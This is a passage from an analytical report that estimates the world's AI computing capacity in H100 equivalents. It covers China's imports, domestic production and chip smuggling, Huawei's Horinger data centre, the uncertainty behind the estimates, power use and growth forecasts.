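Legal sales then nearly stopped. The United States began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In 2026 the United States became willing to license the much faster H200, but it still prohibited Blackwell sales. The licences reportedly cap each customer at 75,000 chips (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). Since an H200 counts as one H100e, six or seven customers buying the maximum would match all the computing power that China had legally imported by the end of 2025.

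Licensed chips may not have been delivered, however. ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its total because nobody had confirmed the orders, and Epoch AI was still unsure in late April 2026 how much the looser rules had changed shipments.

### Chips that China makes

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had supplied about 904,000 H100e by the end of 2025, nearly twice the legal imports, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for 78% of the total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the more powerful Ascend 910Cs. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, supplied about 71,000 H100e, followed by Cambricon with 44,000, Hygon with 27,000 and Baidu's Kunlunxin with 26,000. Five smaller companies add 37,000. The counts for some of them stop in mid-2025, so the true total was probably slightly higher.

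IDC, quoted by CAICT, counted more than 820,000 Chinese AI chips shipped in 2024, 30% of a market of over 2.7 million. ChinaTalk's estimates add up to about 2.4 million Chinese chips over a longer period, which is consistent with IDC's count if shipments rose in 2025. IDC's figures imply that nearly 1.9 million foreign chips were shipped in 2024, far more than the million or so H20s that Nvidia shipped. IDC may be counting weaker models that Epoch AI and ChinaTalk leave out.

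Chinese chips are also hard to convert into H100e. ChinaTalk uses the chips' specified speeds, but few outsiders have tested whether Huawei's hardware and software can reach them.

Factory capacity would allow much higher production. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. If SMIC used all of this capacity to make processors for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions a year. This is a very loose upper limit, because SMIC has other customers and a finished Ascend also needs memory and packaging.

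### Evidence of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China, Epoch AI makes one estimate from evidence of diversion outside China and another from evidence of resale inside it.

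The diversion estimate starts with court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. Together these allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, were diverted or went missing. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the computing power:

- **Supermicro.** American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment specifically claims that $510 million of them arrived, but it also alleges that most of the servers went there through brokers. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did.
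- **Megaspeed.** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's own checks found only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap does not prove that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did.

The other cases are much smaller. In one of them, a plea deal supports the claim that 1,776 H100s reached China.

Epoch AI then has to allow for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

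smuggled chips = chips in known cases × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that became known

Suppose three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, and 80% of the resulting total is accurate. The known cases then come to about 150,000 H100e. The result depends mainly on how much smuggling became known:

| Share that became known | Total smuggled |
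|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the discovery rate. Its central guess for that rate, 25%, is based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are weak analogies for chip smuggling, but there is little better evidence.

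Epoch AI estimates resale by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to carry banned chips. Some sellers sold dozens of chips a month, and one described a single order for 2,000. The Financial Times reported that sellers sold more than $1 billion of chips in about three months of 2025, after the United States restricted the H20.

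Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers operated in 2024 and that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle of both ranges, about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, gives 120,000 chips. The likely total is higher because a few very large sellers raise the average. After adding chips that buyers imported without a broker, Epoch AI gets a median estimate of 700,000 H100e for both years together (90% interval 230,000 to 2.3 million).

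To combine the two estimates, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a value from each and takes a weighted average, with more weight on the diversion estimate. Because both distributions have a long upper tail, averaging raises the combined median to 660,000, close to the higher of the two medians. It also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. Both estimates rely on some of the same cases and press reports, so the published interval is probably too narrow.

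### Other smuggling estimates and Nvidia's position

Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the earlier estimate for 2024. ChinaTalk extended it to 2025.

| Estimate | Year | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
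| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

The estimates are closer when measured in numbers of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more H100s and fewer A100s in 2024 than CNAS does, and more Blackwells in 2025 than ChinaTalk does. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS, so the similarity between the estimates is only weak confirmation. One new case can also change an estimate a lot. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

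Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Newsweek. His change of mind makes it harder to deny that smuggling happens, but does not narrow the range of estimates of how much occurs.

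Smuggled chips do not add to the world total, because Nvidia's revenue already includes their sale. Counting 660,000 H100e as China's means subtracting the same amount from other buyers, mostly those that Epoch AI does not list individually.

### Adding up the parts

The table gives ChinaTalk's estimates, in millions of H100e.

| Source | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
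| Chinese production | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
| Smuggling | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| **Chips in China** | **1.8** | – |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| **Available to Chinese users** | **2.8** | **1.8–4.8** |

If the errors in the first three rows are independent, the 90% interval for chips in China is very roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million. Using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate instead raises the central figure to about 2.0 million. China therefore held perhaps 9–10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

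The official total for that date, 1.6 million H100e, lies between ChinaTalk's total without smuggled chips, 1.4 million, and its total with them, so it is impossible to tell whether the ministry's figure includes smuggled chips. The official total may also be close to ChinaTalk's partly by chance, since the ministry could be counting older chips that ChinaTalk leaves out, or missing some that owners had not yet installed.

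Official capacity then rose by about 1 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, more than the combined capacity of all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. Huawei may have greatly increased production, imports may have resumed, or the ministry may have begun counting more sites. ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's figures stop at the end of 2025, so they cannot be used to tell which of these happened.

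A companion article in ChinaTalk estimated capacity from the demand for computing and also reached about 2.8 million H100e. The supply and demand results were not compared until both estimates were finished. However, in the demand estimate, serving all of China's inference takes only about 237,000 H100e running continuously. More than 90% of the total therefore depends on other steps in the calculation, and the article acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

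### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

American export controls generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they could not buy. These chips add to the computing capacity China can use, but they are not counted in its holdings because the foreign owners' totals already include them.

ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million H100e is the least certain part of its calculation. The largest contributor is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. The estimate also covers Alibaba and Tencent projects in South-East Asia and includes an allowance for unreported rentals. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing goes to Chinese customers, and none would say.

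King gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure is the sum of reported rentals. For the upper figure, King starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracts chips in China, chips whose owners do not rent them out, and chips that the leading American AI developers use. Chinese companies could rent all of the remaining 9 million only if no other customer rented any. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower end.

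ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel long distances. That seems mistaken, since chips training a model in one Malaysian data centre exchange results within the same building, and the distance to China hardly matters. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad, which a reader of the article pointed out, are a more plausible obstacle.

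### Huawei's site at Horinger

A data centre in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is one of the few Chinese sites that outsiders have studied building by building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, all of it provided by Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips.

| Start of operation | Building | Total IT power | Total computing power |
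|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| May 2026 | 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| August 2026 | 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 2 | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |
| February 2028 (forecast) | 6 | 351 MW | 141,000 H100e |

Epoch AI estimated the power partly from the cooling equipment. Its researchers dated the openings by looking for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured streaks on the fans, which appear in satellite images when the fans are turning. They assumed that servers fill about 76% of the racks, the reported rate for the surrounding district. If every rack were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e.

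Horinger has about 14% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only 5.5% of its computing power. Each megawatt at Horinger supports about 480 H100e, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. The next generation of Huawei chips may not close this gap. Epoch AI expects building 6 to house about 76,000 Ascend 950s, which would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per megawatt.

The site's estimated cost, $6.4 billion, is less informative, because it matches Epoch AI's standard cost per gigawatt although construction is cheaper in China.

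Local statistics put the computing capacity of Hohhot as a whole at more than 125 exaflops, 96% of it for AI (Lian, 2026). If the AI share is also measured in 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 121,000 H100e, or three times what Epoch AI counted at Horinger when Lian's article appeared in June. Hohhot is one of China's main computing centres but had only about 6% of the national total, so most of China's capacity must be spread over many other places. A China Mobile site in Harbin, which CAICT describes as the largest single AI cluster of any telecoms operator in the world, has 6.93 exaflops, or about 7,000 H100e.

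### Do low chip counts understate China's position?

Some observers think China is much closer to the United States in AI than its share of the world's chips suggests. Their best evidence is the quality of Chinese models. The Star cites a Stanford report from April 2026 that found the performance gap between leading Chinese and American models had largely closed. This shows that a country can build good models with fewer chips, but it is not evidence that analysts have missed a large number of chips in China.

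The official total probably already includes idle data centres, so China's useful capacity is smaller than the total implies. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2024) reported a glut of AI data centres, and in November 2025 CAICT still found very uneven use, especially at centres that local governments had funded.

Their chips may also be hard to use. Government-built centres often have to use Chinese hardware, and a former manager at the AI company SenseTime told the newspaper that Chinese GPUs worked only with certain models. An executive at the chip designer Moore Threads said in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) that adapting software to each maker's tools costs developers too much. But CAICT reports that one local centre, in Ningbo, is more than 80% in use.

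Huawei joins 384 Ascend chips with fast connections so that they can work almost as one machine. If these are 910Cs, the system has about 295 H100e of computing power, compared with 180 for Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, although each Huawei chip is less than a third as powerful as each Nvidia one. Chinese telecoms companies are also trying to link separate sites. CAICT reports that China Unicom trained a model across 300 kilometres at more than 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster. Such links let developers use weak or scattered chips for larger jobs, but a national total does not reflect this because the links add no computing power.

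Huawei's chips also use a lot of electricity. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, the 384-chip system needs about 620 kilowatts, four times as much as the Nvidia rack. This matters less in China than in the United States, because China has plenty of power and can quickly add more. Huawei can therefore make up for weaker chips by using more of them, while an American company waiting for a grid connection needs the most efficient chips it can get.

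That works only if Huawei can make enough chips. Filling one gigawatt of IT power at Horinger's ratio of chips to power would take about 620,000 Ascend 910Cs, nearly as many as ChinaTalk estimates Huawei had supplied in total. Those chips would provide about 480,000 H100e, a third of Colossus 2's current capacity.

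## How accurate are the totals?

ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the computing power available to Chinese users spans 3 million H100e, while Epoch AI's interval for CoreWeave's chips spans less than 50,000. Both come from Monte Carlo simulations, in which researchers give each uncertain input a range instead of a single value. A computer picks a random value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's case). The middle result becomes the central estimate, and dropping the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results leaves the 90% interval.

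### From ranges to an interval

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2024 is simple enough to follow by hand. It divides the company's yearly rate of spending on computing by the cost of renting one H100e for a year:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 210,000 H100e

The 90% intervals are $2.73–4.47 billion for the spending rate and $1.51–2.52 for the hourly price. Combining the lowest spending with the highest price gives 124,000 H100e, while combining the highest spending with the lowest price gives 338,000. The simulation's interval is narrower, 145,000 to 298,000, because both inputs are unlikely to be that far off at once.

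Each input is uncertain by a factor of a little under 1.3 in either direction. If the two errors always reinforced each other, the result would be uncertain by a factor of 1.65. With independent errors, the factor is only about 1.43, according to this rule:

(ln combined factor)² = (ln first factor)² + (ln second factor)²

The weak point is that researchers choose the ranges themselves. Epoch AI allowed for an error of about 20% in Anthropic's reported spending, which is reasonable but still a judgement. Running the simulation more times will not reveal that a range is too narrow.

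Huawei's 2025 production shows how this can go wrong. Epoch AI considered the first three estimates in the table, which are converted at ChinaTalk's rates.

| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 552,000 H100e |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 386,000 H100e |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 of both together | – | At most 154,000 H100e |
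| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e excludes both Bernstein's figure and the Commerce Department's. Epoch AI had reasons to prefer SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and the Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. But because the interval leaves out two of the three outside estimates, it mainly reflects Epoch AI's confidence in SemiAnalysis's estimate.

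### Which errors cancel?

Suppose an analyst adds up four quarters of equal sales, and each quarter's count could be off by 15%. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the total for the year will typically be off by about 7.5%. If they all come from the same wrong price, the total is off by the full 15%.

Prices are therefore the main concern for the world total. If Epoch AI's prices for Nvidia's chips were 10% too high in every quarter, its Nvidia count would be 9% too low. Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, so the world total would be about 6% too low. There is some evidence that the count is too low, since Epoch AI's Blackwell count was 15% below Nvidia's own figure in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs by the end of that year. If that count is also 15% too low, the world total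 should be about 21.5 million H100e instead of 20 million.

Errors in dividing a known total cancel out. If Epoch AI assigns 100,000 too many of Nvidia's chips to Microsoft, it assigns 100,000 too few to other buyers, and the world total stays the same. Errors in smuggling estimates don't change the world total either, because they only affect which country the chips are counted in.

A good simulation has to specify which errors are correlated. Epoch AI treats the rounding errors in OpenAI's power figures as independent from year to year. For Anthropic's spending, it assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the 2024 and 2025 errors, because a newspaper that misreported one year's figure could well have misreported the next in the same way.

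Shared sources are harder to allow for. Epoch AI uses evidence from SemiAnalysis in its estimates of Nvidia's prices, Amazon's chips, Huawei's production and the rent that OpenAI pays. ChinaTalk takes its Huawei figures from Epoch AI. All three organisations agree about Huawei, but their figures are closer to one estimate than to three independent ones.

### How wide are the intervals?

The world total is usually given without an error range, but the possible errors in its parts suggest a rough one. Assume that the Nvidia count of about 13.2 million H100e could be wrong by 15% (the size of the Blackwell discrepancy), the count of Google's TPUs by about 0.7 million, and the remaining 3.1 million by a quarter. If these errors are independent, the total is about 18 to 22 million. If they all go in the same direction, it could be as low as 16.5 million or as high as 23.5 million.

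| Question | Central estimate | 90% interval | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's running chips | 0.78 million H100e | 0.76–0.81 million | 1.1 |
| All AI chips sold | 20 million | 18–22 million (rough) | 1.2 |
| Alphabet's chips | 5.0 million | 4.3–5.9 million | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's capacity | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's capacity | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
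| Google DeepMind's capacity | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Share of world capacity at known sites | 46% | 30–79% | 2.6 |
| Capacity available to Chinese users | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 0.66 million | 0.29–1.6 million | 5.5 |

All the figures are for the end of 2025, except the share at known sites, which is for December 2026.

The order mostly follows how much the companies have disclosed. CoreWeave publishes its power capacity (though the interval on its estimate is probably too narrow), and chip sellers publish their revenue. For DeepMind, Epoch AI multiplies an uncertain total for Google by a guess about how Google divides its chips. The coverage figure is one uncertain estimate divided by another. Smuggling comes last because smugglers try to leave no records, so the estimate depends on a guess about how much of their trade became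 known.

The world total can be more certain than most of its parts because it can be estimated from the sellers' accounts without knowing who bought the chips.

### What Epoch AI has had to correct

In April 2026, Epoch AI found that its ownership data counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice. It had listed them under Oracle without properly subtracting them from the count for "Other" owners. The mistake added about 1 million H100e, or around 5%, to the total. Correcting it brought the ownership data into line with the sales data.

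| Corrected | Problem | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Wrong timing of Google's switches between TPU models | TPU computing power up 36% |
| February 2026 | Too many Trainium2 chips | World total down by 740,000 H100e |
| April 2026 | Oracle's chips counted twice | Ownership total down by about 1 million H100e |
| November 2026 | Wrong mix of chips at Huawei's Wuhu site | Site's computing power down 45% |
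| November 2026 | Too little capacity at Colossus 2 | Site's computing power up 33% |

The TPU correction would amount to roughly 1 million H100e if it applied equally to all TPUs sold by the end of 2025. The first three corrections therefore each changed a total by about 4–5%, while changes to individual companies and sites were often much larger. Some corrections raised the estimates and others lowered them, so there is no sign that Epoch AI consistently counts too many or too few chips.

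A simulation would not have caught the Oracle mistake, because it varies the inputs but not the structure of the calculation. Comparing two totals that should match is a better way to find such errors, but it works only if somebody keeps both. Epoch AI is unusual in publishing enough of its data and code for outsiders to try this comparison.

### Do the totals fit the electricity figures?

The power that 20 million H100e would need can be compared with energy researchers' separate estimates of data-centre electricity. The table converts each designer's chips into IT power. The ratios for Nvidia, Google and Amazon come from Epoch AI's work on AI developers, and the one for Huawei comes from Horinger. AMD's chips are assumed to be as efficient as Nvidia's.

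| Designer | Computing power sold by end of 2025 | H100e per megawatt | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.2 million H100e | 945 | 14.0 GW |
| Google | 3.7 million | 1,009 | 3.7 GW |
| Amazon | 1.2 million | 754 | 1.6 GW |
| AMD | 1.2 million | 945 | 1.3 GW |
| Huawei | 0.7 million | 480 | 1.5 GW |

The total is about 22 GW, or 29 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.3. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that global AI power capacity was comparable to New York State's peak use, which is roughly 30 GW. Both figures start from Epoch AI's chip counts, so their agreement shows only that the arithmetic is consistent.

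Sites draw roughly 70% of their peak power on average, so they use less electricity than their capacity implies. At that rate, the about 12 to 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 would use about 105–140 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that all the world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024. The AI chips would therefore need a quarter to a third of that amount.

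The comparison is a little tighter for the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there, which implies that AI chips in the country use 76–101 TWh a year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put the electricity use of all American data centres at 176 TWh in 2023 and projected 325–580 TWh for 2028. Steady growth between those figures gives about 240–320 TWh a year at the end of 2025, so AI chips would account for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the total.

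Those shares are plausible, but they are only a weak test of the chip count. The test would reveal a count that was three times too low, because AI would then need nearly all the electricity that American data centres use, but it would miss an error of 20%, or probably even 50%. The American total for late 2025 is also partly a projection.

The most serious outside challenge is Bernstein's estimate that the AI equipment shipped in 2025 needed 27 GW. If that is right and the chips were as efficient as Epoch AI assumes, the world total at the end of 2025 would be about 28 million H100e. That total is hard to reconcile with the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI calculates could have supported only about 11% more chips that year.

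### Comparing older estimates with newer ones

A public estimate from late 2024 put that year's computing costs at about $7 billion for OpenAI and about $2 billion for Anthropic. The press later reported $6.8 billion and $2.5 billion. The estimate was less accurate on chip production. Its author used TSMC's packaging capacity to forecast that Nvidia would make about 5 million Blackwells in 2025, but Epoch AI counts 3.4 million. Even if Epoch AI's count is 15% too low, the forecast was about 25% too high. The author noted that Epoch AI's figures for 2024 mostly agreed with the estimate, but expected that both were based on much of the same evidence.

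The reported spending also casts some doubt on Epoch AI's preferred estimate that OpenAI had 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024. Epoch AI describes this as reasonably consistent with its spending-based estimate of 506,000, because the intervals overlap. But if OpenAI's computing power grew at a constant percentage rate from 103,000 H100e to 384,000 during the year, it averaged only about 213,000. Spending $6.8 billion on that much computing power would mean paying about $3.60 per H100e-hour, when one-year rentals of H100s had fallen to a little over $2 an hour.

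OpenAI may have been paying for many older A100s, which cost more for the same computing power, or its spending may have covered more than chips. If neither is true, the power-based estimate for 2024 is too low. A higher figure for 2024 would lower OpenAI's estimated growth in 2025. If it started the year with 506,000 H100e, its capacity grew about 3.4-fold in 2025 instead of 4.5-fold.

Company accounts also provide a small test of ChinaTalk's method. ChinaTalk estimated that the Chinese designer Cambricon had supplied 170,000 AI chips. Epoch AI later calculated from Cambricon's annual report that the company sold about 135,000 of its main AI chip in 2024 and 2025. ChinaTalk's figure is about a quarter higher, though it may include older models. The difference is less than 10,000 H100e, too small to affect even the total for China.

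### What H100e leaves out

Even a perfect count in H100e would measure only the chips' peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, and that speed is not always clear. Published specifications for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the chip could count as anything from 0.28 to 0.40 H100e. Cambricon's main chip counts as 0.26 H100e by its reported 8-bit speed, but would count as 0.35 by its reported 16-bit speed.

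The larger problem is that peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how fast a chip runs inference. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. The chips often spend more time waiting for data than calculating, so a chip with fast memory can do well at inference even if its arithmetic is slow.

ChinaTalk considers Nvidia's H20 arguably better than an H100 at inference, yet China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents. If each one counted as a full H100, the estimate for chips in China would rise from 1.8 million H100 equivalents to about 3.1 million. That larger figure would overstate their capacity for training, where the H20's slow arithmetic is a handicap.

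Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to deal with this problem. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains that the index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes the index as a model of how much work each chip can do on a fixed set of tasks, with results given in GB300 equivalents.

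The tasks are agentic, meaning that an AI model works through many steps, such as editing code and running tests. The chips must keep a long record of each agent's earlier steps in memory. For this work, one GB300 counts as about 25 H100s in the index, although it is only 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. Much of the advantage comes from the connections between chips. A GB300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon.

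In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The average H100e therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents over that year, as GB300s and similar chips replaced older designs in sales.

GB200s and GB300s made up roughly 40% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Weighted by the index, they provide about 87% of the world's agentic inference capacity, if the GB200 is as good at agentic work as the GB300 and all other chips do no more per H100e than an H100. The true share is probably lower, since Google's newer TPUs should do better than H100s. If an H20 matches an H100 on agentic work, China's 1.5 million H20s have the agentic capacity of about 60,000 GB300s.

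Some independent evidence supports such large differences. The AA-AgentPerf benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, replays real coding tasks and measures how many agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 supported 57.5 agents and an H200 supported 1.4, a 41-fold difference.

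The exact ratio depends heavily on what counts as acceptable. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Rubin system produced about 49,000 tokens a second when serving 1,536 requests at once, but only 800 when serving five. With 1,536 requests, users could wait more than nine seconds for an answer to begin, compared with about a fifth of a second with five. Anyone building an index has to choose a point between such extremes, and a different choice could change the ranking of chips.

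Equipment and software outside the chips also affect output. The storage company WEKA and the neocloud Nebius tested a server with eight B300s and found that adding shared storage for the agents' records raised its output 3.7-fold. WEKA has a commercial interest in that result, but no chip count could capture such a gain. The Inference Performance Index is a better guide than H100e to how many agents the world's chips could run. H100e is still better suited to limits on training, and anyone can calculate it from a data sheet.

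### How long do the chips last?

The world total is a sum of past sales, so it still includes chips that their owners have thrown away. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years. ChinaTalk does not subtract burnt-out chips either.

Retiring every chip at the age of three would have made little difference to the total so far, because so many of the chips are new. Nvidia and Google sold only about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022, and four quarters at that rate would come to less than 2% of the stock at the end of 2025.

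The effect will grow if sales slow down. When the total of all chips ever sold grows at a steady rate, the share older than a given age is:

share = 1 ÷ (yearly growth)^(age in years)

| Growth of the total per year | Share older than 3 years | Share older than 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6% | 0.4% |
| 2-fold | 13% | 2% |
| 1.5-fold | 30% | 9% |

At 1.5-fold growth, ignoring retirements would make the total wrong by anything from 9% to 30%, depending on the lifespan.

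Some chips fail much earlier. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faulty GPU memory caused another 72. That rate is equivalent to about 9% of the GPUs a year. If every fault destroyed a chip, the world's working stock would be about 9% smaller than cumulative sales. The true loss must be lower, because technicians can repair or replace many faulty GPUs. Smuggled chips may be an exception, since Nvidia does not service them.

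Depreciation schedules show how long companies expect their equipment to be useful. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years at the same time. These are accounting judgements, and both companies can keep using a server after its book value reaches zero.

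A shortage of power could lead owners to retire chips that still work. By the index's figures, a megawatt of GB300s can do about 16 times as much agentic work as a megawatt of H100s, so an owner of a site with no spare power has a strong reason to replace the older chips. But owners can still rent out old chips while computing is this scarce. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, which opened in 2024.

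### What the errors do to a forecast

Forecasters often start from the current total and assume that a past growth rate will continue. The two most quoted rates are 2.5-fold a year, for quarterly sales since 2024, and 3.3-fold a year, for the period since 2022. Bogaart and colleagues apply the lower rate to new capacity, while Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* applies the higher rate to all available capacity.

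The table starts from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, with sales of 4 million in the last quarter, and gives the total at the end of 2028.

| Yearly growth | Applied to quarterly sales | Applied to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 306 million H100e | 313 million H100e |
| 3.3-fold | 562 million H100e | 719 million H100e |

Whether the growth applies to sales or to the total makes almost no difference at the lower rate, but at the higher rate the choice adds 157 million H100e, nearly eight times the stock at the end of 2025.

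An error in the starting total affects the forecast far less than the choice of growth rate. If the count for 2025 is 11% too low, the forecast for 2028 will be too, and at 2.5-fold growth the world will reach any given level about six weeks earlier than expected. Assuming that sales grow 3.3-fold instead of 2.5-fold raises the 2028 figure by 84%, or about eight months of growth at the lower rate. After one year, the two forecasts are still close, at 56 million and 49 million.

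Forecasts of inference capacity depend even more on whether recent growth continues. Three more years of growth at 4.6-fold a year would multiply inference capacity by 97, while computing power growing 2.6-fold a year would increase 18-fold. But part of the recent gain in inference capacity came from moving from groups of eight chips to groups of 72, a change the industry can make only once. Sustaining the 4.6-fold rate would require chip designers to keep finding improvements of the same size.

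The totals can also be checked against what the chips would cost. At Bernstein's October prices for Rubin, $100 billion buys about 5.7 million H100e. At those prices, the chips added by the end of 2028, with their buildings, would cost about $5 trillion if sales grew 2.5-fold a year and $9.5 trillion if they grew 3.3-fold. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $715–760 billion in total in 2026, including on warehouses. Later generations of chips may be cheaper for the same performance, but even the slower growth would require spending to rise well above its 2026 level.
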